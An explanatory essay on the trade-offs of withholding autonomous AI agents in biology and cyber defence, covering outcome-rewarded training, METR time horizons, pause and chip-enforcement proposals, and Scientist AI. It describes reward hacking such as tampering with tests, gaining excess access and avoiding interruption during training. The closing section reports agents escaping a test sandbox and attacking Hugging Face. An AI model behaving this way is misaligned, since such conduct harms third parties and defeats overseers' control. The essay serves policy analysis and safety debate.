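# What would be lost in science and cyber defence by withholding autonomous AI agents

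## Research agents, security agents and what withholding them would mean

A research agent is an AI system that reads papers, analyses data and develops hypotheses to answer a scientific question with little human direction. A security agent does comparable work on software, where it finds flaws, proves that they are real or fixes them. Developers build both on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The strongest agents seem to owe much of their ability to training in which a model works on a task for a long time and the developer rewards it only for the final result. Under some proposals for safer AI, developers would give up this kind of training. The losses would probably appear first in biology and cyber defence, because work in both involves long sequences of steps and good results can prevent deaths or break-ins.

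### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of writing and code, hiding the next word each time, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to give the right word a higher probability. The resulting model holds a great deal of information but only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort.

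Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The developer sets a task, collects many attempts from the model, scores each one, and adjusts the parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The whole loop can take seconds on a short maths problem, because a program can compare the answer with the key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training, since programs can check solutions in both fields.

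Now stretch the task. The model gets a program with a flaw in it, some tools and four hours. It takes perhaps 400 steps: it reads files, runs the program, makes a change, undoes it. At the end an automatic test checks whether the flaw has gone and the program still works, and the whole run earns a single score. That is long-horizon outcome-rewarded training: reinforcement learning in which a model works through many steps and the developer rewards the final result. In simplified form, the difference from rewarding approved steps looks like this:

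- Outcome reward: change to the model = R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₄₀₀)
- Step approval: change to the model = r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + r₄₀₀g₄₀₀

Each g is the small adjustment that makes one step more likely. R is the final score relative to the average attempt, so a failed run makes its steps less likely. Each r is an overseer's rating of one step, given when the model proposes it, before the overseer sees how the run ends.

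With the outcome reward, every step of a successful run gets the same credit, including steps that did nothing or were mistakes. Developers need many runs to separate the useful steps from the rest, and each run takes hours of computing. They accept this because they only have to recognise success, not know how to reach it. A model can find routes that no human demonstrated, and can learn to recover at step 90 from a mistake at step 30. The resulting agents are very valuable to their heaviest users. In the survey behind OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, the company's researchers said what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The respondents work for a firm that sells such agents, and they build AI rather than medicines, but these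 are still large shares of a team's resources.

The same freedom worries some safety researchers. If the reward depends on a test passing, tampering with the test also earns the reward. Over a long task, gaining more access than the job needs or avoiding an interruption may also raise the score, and training then strengthens those habits along with the useful ones. One remedy is to keep tasks short enough for an overseer to review everything the model did to earn its score. The other is to reward steps that an overseer approves. But overseers can only reward steps whose value they can see, so some good but surprising approaches are lost along with the bad ones. Nobody has established how much ability is lost with them, and much of the dispute about what would be lost depends on the answer.

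Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America. Software flaws are close to the ideal case, because a computer can rerun the program and check whether it still crashes. Testing a hypothesis about why neurons age, however, may take months in a laboratory.

### The agents, their tools and the flaws they look for

Developers turn models into agents with scaffolds, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. A scaffold is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a division of labour, for instance by assigning the literature search to one copy of the model and the statistics to another. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the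 best minimally scaffolded model in late 2024, though the gap had narrowed in AISI's later tests. A ban on one kind of training would not affect scaffolds, so some agents would remain available.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent of the same name. A scientist gives it an objective and a dataset, and it alternates between data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours. A predictor only answers or generates when asked, and pursues no goal across steps. The standard example is a protein-structure model, which takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a likely folded shape.

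One kind of security agent is the cyber reasoning system, a fully automatic flaw-finder that teams built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that finds a flaw, produces an input that proves the flaw is real, writes a fix, then rebuilds the program and reruns its tests. Traditional tools mostly cover one of these stages and leave the rest to people.

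The terms for security flaws are easiest to understand by following one flaw over time. Suppose a popular image viewer contains a mistake that lets an attacker use a doctored picture to take over the computer.

- While the maker does not know of the mistake, or has not yet fixed it, it is a **zero-day**.
- A working method of using a flaw to attack a system is an **exploit**. Here it is the doctored picture.
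- The maker's correction, a change to the software that removes the flaw, is a **patch**.
- After the patch comes out the flaw is public, but it stays open on every machine without the update. There it is an **n-day**. A hospital that updates its computers once a quarter could be exposed for three months.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is one. The developer cannot take it back afterwards.

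### How long a task a model can finish alone

The usual yardstick comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

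p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The number of interest is h, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they can complete. Success rates also vary among tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

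The horizon has risen steeply. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's 2025 paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) later put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Newsroom America gives four months.

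By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart therefore safely supports only a lower bound of about 16 hours at a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reported METR's next round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America, this round added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

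Sixteen hours on METR's tasks differs greatly from sixteen hours of somebody's job. METR compares its times with what a new hire or freelance contractor with little knowledge of the project would need, and its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse when a person judges the whole result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the tasks are too contrived, and the sample of timed humans too small and biased, to support much of a conclusion. That seems too strong, since models keep solving tasks that earlier models failed, but it is a fair warning against reading the hours literally. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30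 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Figures from real work are lower. In October 2026 agents completed 46% of OpenAI's own research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those in the four-to-eight-hour range, up from 13%. Success also varied by type of task: agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam requires 80% success instead of 50% and estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI (after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools) and 9 minutes inside Google. He finds the benchmark-based estimates 33 and 41 times higher. Part of that gap arises because METR times newcomers, who may take hours to do what an insider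 does in minutes; Naam mentions estimates of up to a tenfold difference. The rest seems to reflect a real difference between tidy and untidy tasks. For science and security, the lower figures are probably the better guide where the work resembles an ordinary job, and METR's where a machine can check the answer.

### Not training, not sharing, and waiting

Three policies go under the name of holding AI back, and they leave very different things in people's hands.

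Withholding means that developers do not train agents with long-horizon outcome rewards. Pretrained models, chatbots, models trained by reinforcement on short tasks, predictors and older security tools would remain. A rule covering only future training would also leave existing models in use, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the AI commentator Zvi listed among the new models of November 2026 in *AI #195*. A stricter rule could require companies to withdraw such models, but it could not remove copies of open-weight models from private machines. In a report covering models up to October 2025, AISI estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by four to eight months. Developers publish little about how they split training between short and long tasks, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which current models a strict rule would cover.

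Restricting access means training the agent and then deciding who may use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models when METR investigated the company, with training runs that finished between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable one said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. The public had only the older models and missed these gains. A variant called differential access gives a capable model to defenders before, or instead of, everyone else. Restricting access does not remove any risk that comes from training the agent.

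A pause stops some or all training until a set date or until some condition is met, while every model already in service stays usable. The best-known recent proposal is milder. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown at all the leading laboratories. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A second essay followed, and Zvi reports in *AI #197* that it sets out five things AI legislation should include. The slowdown Amodei proposed would slow the development of all frontier models, however they are trained. A one-year pause delays benefits by at most about a year, whereas under withholding with no end date, some benefits are lost until another method reaches the same ability.

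### Forgone benefit

The cost of any of these policies is the forgone benefit: what the world would get with the agents, minus what it would get from the best substitutes, added up over the length of the delay. For a delay of T years,

forgone benefit = (A₁ − S₁) + (A₂ − S₂) + … + (A_T − S_T)

where A is a year's benefit with the agents and S is the same year's benefit with the best remaining tools and people.

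The loss from withholding security agents is the difference between the number of flaws defenders would fix with them and the number they would fix without them. In an invented example, defenders with agents would fix 1,000 serious flaws a year in a group of important programs, or 2,000 over a two-year delay. Arguments tend to cite this gross figure. Without the agents, defenders using older tools, short-task models and human auditors would fix 700 flaws in the first year and, as the tools improve, 800 in the second. The delay would therefore mean 500 fewer fixes, a quarter of the gross figure. If the substitutes managed only 100 fixes a year, the loss would be 1,800, close to the gross figure. An impressive record for the agents is therefore weak evidence of a large loss until someone measures the substitutes on the same job.

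Even the 500 flaws are fixed late rather than never. If the agents arrive at the end of the second year and clear the backlog at once, the 300 flaws from the first year will have stayed open about a year and a half longer than necessary, and the 200 from the second about six months longer. That makes 550 flaw-years of extra exposure. The number of break-ins that result depends on how many of those flaws attackers find in the meantime.

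## The case that withholding the agents costs too much

People who think withholding the agents would sacrifice too much include the heads of AI companies, officials who fund cyber defence, members of the Trump administration and parts of the press. Most of them argue against stopping or slowing AI in general, rather than against a rule on one kind of training. Their arguments apply to withholding only where the benefits they expect come from agents, and in several cases it is less clear than it looks that they do.

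### The medical argument

The fullest version comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Applied to withholding, the argument runs as follows:

1. Medicine advances mainly through a small number of discoveries, and a shortage of skilled research time limits how fast they come.
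2. Research agents can multiply that time.
3. The tools that would remain under withholding cannot.
4. Earlier discoveries lead to earlier treatments.
5. So each year without the agents leaves people untreated whom the agents would have helped.

Amodei argues mostly for the first premise. He guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. The same few people tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries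 also do not depend on one another, so many researchers could work on them in parallel.

For the second premise, Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means a tool for analysing data. The argument bears on withholding autonomous agents because a virtual biologist has to carry a project through a very long series of steps.

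By Amodei's numbers, a treatment that ordinary research would find in 30 years would arrive in about 3. A one-year pause would delay it to year 4, and people who needed it during that extra year would go without. Withholding the agents indefinitely would push it back towards year 30, unless developers found another way to build equally capable systems.

Amodei also describes limits on how much AI could speed up research. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human ones often take years. Clean data are scarce, and living things are so complicated that researchers struggle to isolate a single cause. Clinical trials add further delays. He is "very skeptical" that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because each round of experiments takes a minimum amount of time, no matter how many run in parallel. He also describes his numbers as guesses.

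The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast start only when powerful AI exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei again defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he still expected such a system to need another year or two of progress. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) suggests that Americans are entitled to ask which diseases AI has cured so far. That is a fair question about the industry's promises, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because the 5 to 10 years haven't started. The argument is therefore mostly about what today's agents might become. Amodei's best existing example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and would still be available if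 agents were withheld.

Other writers make more modest claims. *Must AI cure cancer?*, published in Faster, Please!, starts from Eroom's Law, the observation that the cost of developing a medicine has roughly doubled every nine years. It cites a Goldman Sachs analysis of about 100 drug candidates developed with AI. Their overall success rate was about 10%, compared with 6% historically. If that difference lasts, a thousand candidates would yield about 100 medicines instead of 60. But the AI systems behind these candidates help scientists design and choose molecules, which does not obviously require an agent.

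Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026) has the same problem. It warns that a slowdown would lead to missed insights and delayed diagnoses, but most of its examples are narrow tools rather than agents, such as a model that recognises heart attacks from an electrocardiogram and Google's AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene regulation. These examples are good reasons not to regulate all AI alike, but they do little to justify continuing to train agents.

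### How much delay Amodei would accept

During 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would continue. He saw room only for a "slight moderation", which export controls on chips would make possible by slowing the autocracies. In June he also called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block their release.

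In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. By then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. He still recognises what people lose by waiting for AI's benefits, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he believes that an extra year or two, spent on making AI safer, could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023, he had seen little sense in a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks.

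Amodei's latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He still supports a slowdown, and Anthropic has begun one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces his announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new frontier model to help build its successor.

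The best-known advocate of the medical argument would accept delays to some cures in exchange for safety. He weighs the harm of delay against the danger, and thinks a year or two may be justified. In his view, withholding the agents with no end date would do far more harm.

Some opponents doubt that a short pause would stay short. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post, that recent progress depends on rapidly rising investment, and that investors who lose confidence are hard to win back. A pause would then probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of scarce funding and slow progress, and T in the formula for forgone benefit would be much larger than planned. Withholding agents could have the same effect if investors are mainly paying for the prospect of them, though how investors would respond is a guess.

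### The security argument

In medicine a delay leaves patients no worse off than they are today. In security, defenders who stand still can lose ground, because they have opponents:

1. Software in use contains more flaws than people can find and fix.
2. Attackers will use agents to find those flaws, whatever defenders do.
3. Older tools and human experts cannot make up the difference.
4. So defenders who refrain from using agents will fall behind and suffer more break-ins.

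The first premise comes from DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast about the AI Cyber Challenge. The agency's director, Stephen Winchell, describes "ancient digital scaffolding that's holding everything up" and calls the problem "beyond human scale". Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, explains that critical infrastructure depends heavily on software that volunteers maintain with the help of donations, while states and less sophisticated attackers probe it constantly. Somebody also has to write a working patch for each flaw found, and Carney thinks this is where defenders most need automation.

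Systems in DARPA's contest found 54 of 70 planted flaws at about $152 per successful task, and the agency's officials took these results as proof that machines can supply the missing labour. Kathleen Fisher, who directs DARPA's Information Innovation Office, hopes they will end a "learned helplessness" about insecure software. Jennifer Roberts, of the health research agency ARPA-H, says hospitals rely on many kinds of devices that must work around the clock, and a delay of minutes can harm patients. She also says a third of American hospitals are at risk of bankruptcy and a cyberattack could close one for good. These officials were promoting their own programme rather than opposing limits on AI training. According to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI provided the contestants with models,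 so the results don't show how much the models contributed and how much the scaffolds did.

Michael Brown, whose team came second, explains that scale matters so much to defenders because they have to be right everywhere and all the time, while an attacker has to be right only once. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker finds 20 of them at random. If defenders have fixed 90, the attacker still has about a 90% chance of holding at least one that works. If they have fixed 99, the chance falls to 20%. But if the attacker uses agents to find 40 flaws and defenders have still fixed only 99, the chance doubles to 40%.

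In the press and in government, opponents of a pause rely mostly on the second premise. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight hacking program against Taiwanese government websites, so an agreement to prevent such tools would come too late. "Unilateral disarmament does not work", it concludes, "especially for a country already under attack." The article was responding to the writer Sebastian Mallaby's proposal for an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States.

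President Trump makes a broader claim about national power. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that he rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. If they are right, almost any loss from restraint is too great. But Trump and Bessent assert this rather than argue for it, and their claim is little help in estimating how many flaws defenders would leave open without the agents.

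### Are the substitutes poor?

Both arguments hold only if the remaining tools are much worse than the agents. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, objects that people are "nowhere near making the most of the AI that we already have". She thinks today's models could transform science and medicine even if developers never built anything stronger.

In medicine, the reply draws on Amodei's distinction between a tool and a virtual biologist. A tool that improves analysis helps, but people still have to do everything else. In security, Roberts says that "the off the shelf tools are not cutting it". Fisher adds that contestants had expected traditional program analysis to win, but saw during the competition how much the language models contributed.

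Rodriguez's objection is strong against a rule that covers only future training, but much weaker against one that also requires developers to withdraw existing agents. The replies are also incomplete, because they compare agents only with data-analysis tools and traditional security software. Capable language models trained on short tasks would still be available if agents were withheld, and neither reply shows that those models would be poor substitutes.

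### Is discovery the limiting step?

The medical argument also fails if most new ideas would have to wait to be developed. In *F Cancer*, Marcus draws on an essay by Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, to argue that financial obstacles often stop a medicine before scientific ones do. New antibiotics lose money because doctors must use them sparingly to avoid resistance. Further work on tanespimycin became hard to justify because the drug was difficult to produce and its patent was close to expiring. Marcus also doubts that current AI understands biology well enough. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) likewise calls predictions that AI will cure all diseases overblown and oversimplified.

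Amodei answers the objection about trials well, but his answer about money is weaker. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need very large studies to detect the small effect. A drug that works very well needs a smaller trial and can qualify for faster approval, like the COVID vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months. In June he conceded that without reform, a large number of new candidates would "jam or overload" the regulators, who typically take 7 to 8 years over a drug. He wants them to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments.

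His reply on money is that medicine has an unusually good record of putting inventions to use once they exist. That record doesn't help when a company abandons a drug halfway through development for lack of profit. More discoveries might still produce some treatments good enough to be worth selling, but lack of profit would still hold back antibiotics.

### Are attackers free of the restraint?

The security argument depends heavily on attackers having agents that defenders give up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that governments could change this. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it safely could.

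The holders reply that no such deal would last. Amodei sees no meaningful way to enforce one. The Free Beacon notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, although four in more than half a century could equally be considered a success. Verification seems a more serious difficulty. The New Indian Express observes that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Beijing's first response, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was to dismiss Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

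In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so the benefits of AI and Amodei's confidence in building it safely would have to justify continuing.

The medical and security arguments against withholding are also in tension. If rivals would build the agents nearly as fast anyway, patients would probably get most of the new treatments nearly as soon, so a single company that held back would cause little medical loss. That loss is largest when every developer holds back, but then attackers would have only existing models. Opponents of withholding therefore cannot add the worst medical loss to the worst security loss. The two come closest to occurring together if law-abiding laboratories everywhere obey a ban and a hostile state secretly breaks it, using its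 agents for attack and sharing no medicines.

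## The case that restraint costs little and avoids harm

The opposite case also starts from Rodriguez's remark that people have barely begun to use today's AI. Its supporters think most of the benefit would survive restraint, because existing models would stay in use, new kinds of AI could help with science without acting on their own, and people could direct capable models through short tasks. They add that the agents have begun to do harm, so giving some of them up brings a gain as well as a loss. Most of these writers want to slow or stop the training of all frontier models, which is a bigger sacrifice than withholding agents. If they are right that the world would lose little even then, it should lose less by withholding agents alone.

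### Keeping the models that already exist

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, released on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries audit each other's AI chips and raise a shared limit on capability together, holding it for some years in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that people who hope for a cancer cure by 2050 would get one by 2035 under the plan.

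That promise depends on agents, because in the scenario millions or even billions of expert-level AIs do the research. Plan A therefore supports the view that the world can go more slowly without losing too much, but it offers little evidence on whether the world could do without agents.

The group's "Plan S" is closer to withholding, because it stops developers from creating new AIs but lets them keep running existing ones. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo guesses that even if progress stopped completely, AI would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. He thinks people have hardly explored what existing models can do, or the scaffolds and businesses they could build around them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* makes the milder claim that new ways of integrating AI into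 products could still bring gains during a significant slowdown. The Centre for Future Generations' *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible* also predicts that today's systems will transform society without further breakthroughs.

These judgements are about the whole economy, and nobody has measured the effect on science and cyber defence. A frozen model that handled most of the world's paperwork could change as much as the internet did without curing any diseases. Still, wider adoption of existing agents could plausibly bring large gains in research. Suppose an agent would be useful to 10,000 laboratories and 500 use it today. Adoption alone could then multiply its benefit by twenty. After that the benefit would level off, whereas newer agents would have kept improving.

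A freeze would also release computing power. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stopgap pause in which companies might have to use all their computing power to run models for customers. A company that now uses half of it for training and research could then do twice as much work for customers with its existing models.

Like Rodriguez's objection, Kokotajlo's guess assumes that people keep the agents already in use, so it doesn't cover a stricter rule that would make companies withdraw them.

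Even the planners don't want to wait indefinitely. Alexander worries that a long agreement would collapse, that someone cheating with hidden chips would eventually catch up, and that training would become cheap enough for anyone. Waiting also prolongs other dangers that AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics. For these reasons, he thinks the delay could last decades but not centuries. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, concedes that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan. For them, it gives up several years of ordinary progress to avoid a danger that isn't near.

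### Chips that can run a model but not train one

A years-long freeze would need enforcement. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing to build it into the hardware. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

Running a model, or inference, sends data through fixed parameters. Training also has to work out how each parameter should change and store the new value. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs, so a developer could not practically build a new frontier model even with a large number of them. Under the proposal, factories would switch from making chips that can train to making inference-only ones, and governments would register and monitor the old chips until they were replaced.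 The proposed stop would last about ten years.

Much of the appeal of a pause is that people would keep using existing AI. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three members of the group point out that chips with a single model built into the circuitry already exist. They make little commercial sense today because new models replace old ones so quickly. A long pause would remove that problem, so existing models might become cheaper to run.

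The chip industry is unusually easy to control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, which would be hard to disguise. *The Closing Window* (2026) agrees that governments could monitor new production, but says chips already sold are much harder to track. Alexander reports an estimate that the two powers could find 98.5% of them.

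Until the new chips arrive, inspectors would have to check that the old ones were only running models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for at least one of three safeguards: a method that accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or checks on outputs that leave less than 0.01% of capacity for hidden messages. Its author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards. A comment on Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* adds that monitoring becomes harder if people may keep using established models, because violations can be hidden among legitimate activity. Allowing this use therefore reduces what is lost in a pause but also makes the pause easier to break.

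The chips would halt every kind of large training run, including runs for big new predictors in biology that a rule on long-horizon rewards would still allow. The authors suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could train models openly for declared purposes. If governments agreed to set up these sites, the predictors could be trained there. The authors also accept that nobody may be able to detect someone who trains a small model on a single computer.

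### Scientist AI

Another way to keep the benefits is to build systems that reason well and do nothing else. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, and his colleagues propose one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think an agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways of acting on the world. Their Scientist AI would have only the intelligence. Its world model would generate theories about what causes what, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

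Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in mice but fails in people. The system proposes explanations and weighs them with Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

A theory gains probability if it was plausible to begin with and made the observed data likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the human liver destroys the drug too quickly and a 50% chance that human tumours lack the protein it attacks. If a higher dose has a 60% chance of working under the liver theory and a 5% chance under the protein theory, its overall chance of working is the average, 32.5%.

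Choosing an experiment can be a question too. Statisticians have a standard measure for it, the expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the theories now − average uncertainty after the result

Two equally likely theories carry one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Suppose a blood test has a 90% chance of showing low levels of the drug if the liver theory is right, and a 10% chance if the protein theory is. Whatever the result, one theory's probability rises to 90% and the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. Repeating the mouse experiment would provide no information, because both theories predict the same result. The scientist sees the experiments ranked by expected information, considers the cost and the risk to patients, and decides what to do.

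This procedure scores the system only on the accuracy of its probabilities, not on whether the drug succeeds. A research agent rewarded when a judge accepts its finding can also earn that reward by making a weak finding look strong. Scoring only accuracy removes that incentive, at least on paper.

The obvious objection is that nobody has shown this working at the level of the best agents. Bengio and his colleagues describe a research plan and say only that such a system could "in principle" speed up science. One difficulty is the number of possible theories. If each of 40 genes either plays a part in a disease or doesn't, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A real system would have to approximate the calculation, and its users might not notice when the approximation went wrong.

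Supporters can point to predictors such as AlphaFold as proof that AI without goals can be valuable. In a comment on *The costs of caution*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, one reader argues that caution about language models need not delay medicine, to the extent that medical AI doesn't resemble them. This argument holds for protein structures, where a predictor answers one well-defined kind of question, but not for Amodei's virtual biologist, which would probably be a language model in a scaffold. The objection to relying on Scientist AI therefore largely succeeds for the next few years, and estimates of what would be lost by withholding agents should give it little weight over that period. Scientist AI deserves more weight over ten years, particularly if money and researchers moved to it from agents.

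### Short runs under human direction

People could also manage a long project themselves, deciding what comes next and giving a model only the short parts. Existing kinds of AI, trained on short tasks, would be enough for this.

Kosmos, the research agent described earlier, can work for up to 12 hours. If a scientist split the same work into 24 half-hour runs and spent ten minutes after each one reading the result and choosing the next step, that would take four hours of the scientist's attention. If checking the final report of an autonomous run takes one hour, the scientist could supervise eight autonomous projects in an eight-hour day, but only two step-by-step ones.

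How much slower analysis matters depends on what happens next. If every project then waits six months for a laboratory test, the slower analysis sets medicine back very little, unless the laboratory runs short of good ideas to test. The delay matters more in security, because defenders have thousands of programs to check, and working at a quarter of the speed could mean a quarter as many fixes.

The example probably exaggerates the difference. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, so people have to check long runs carefully anyway. An error caught after half an hour also wastes less work than one caught after twelve hours. But reviewers get tired, and someone who has approved 23 reasonable steps may barely read the 24th.

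Having a person review a model's steps doesn't undo its training. A model already trained on the results of long tasks may have picked up bad habits, which the reviewer has to catch each time. A developer who withheld autonomous agents would not have rewarded those habits over long tasks, though training on short tasks can reward cheating too. But withholding gives up whatever skill at long tasks the model would have gained, and nobody knows how much of it human direction can replace.

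### Agents that reached real organisations

The other half of the case is that restraint avoids harm. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Kokotajlo, Hugging Face was puzzled that the intruder went for its cybersecurity datasets instead of trying to steal money.

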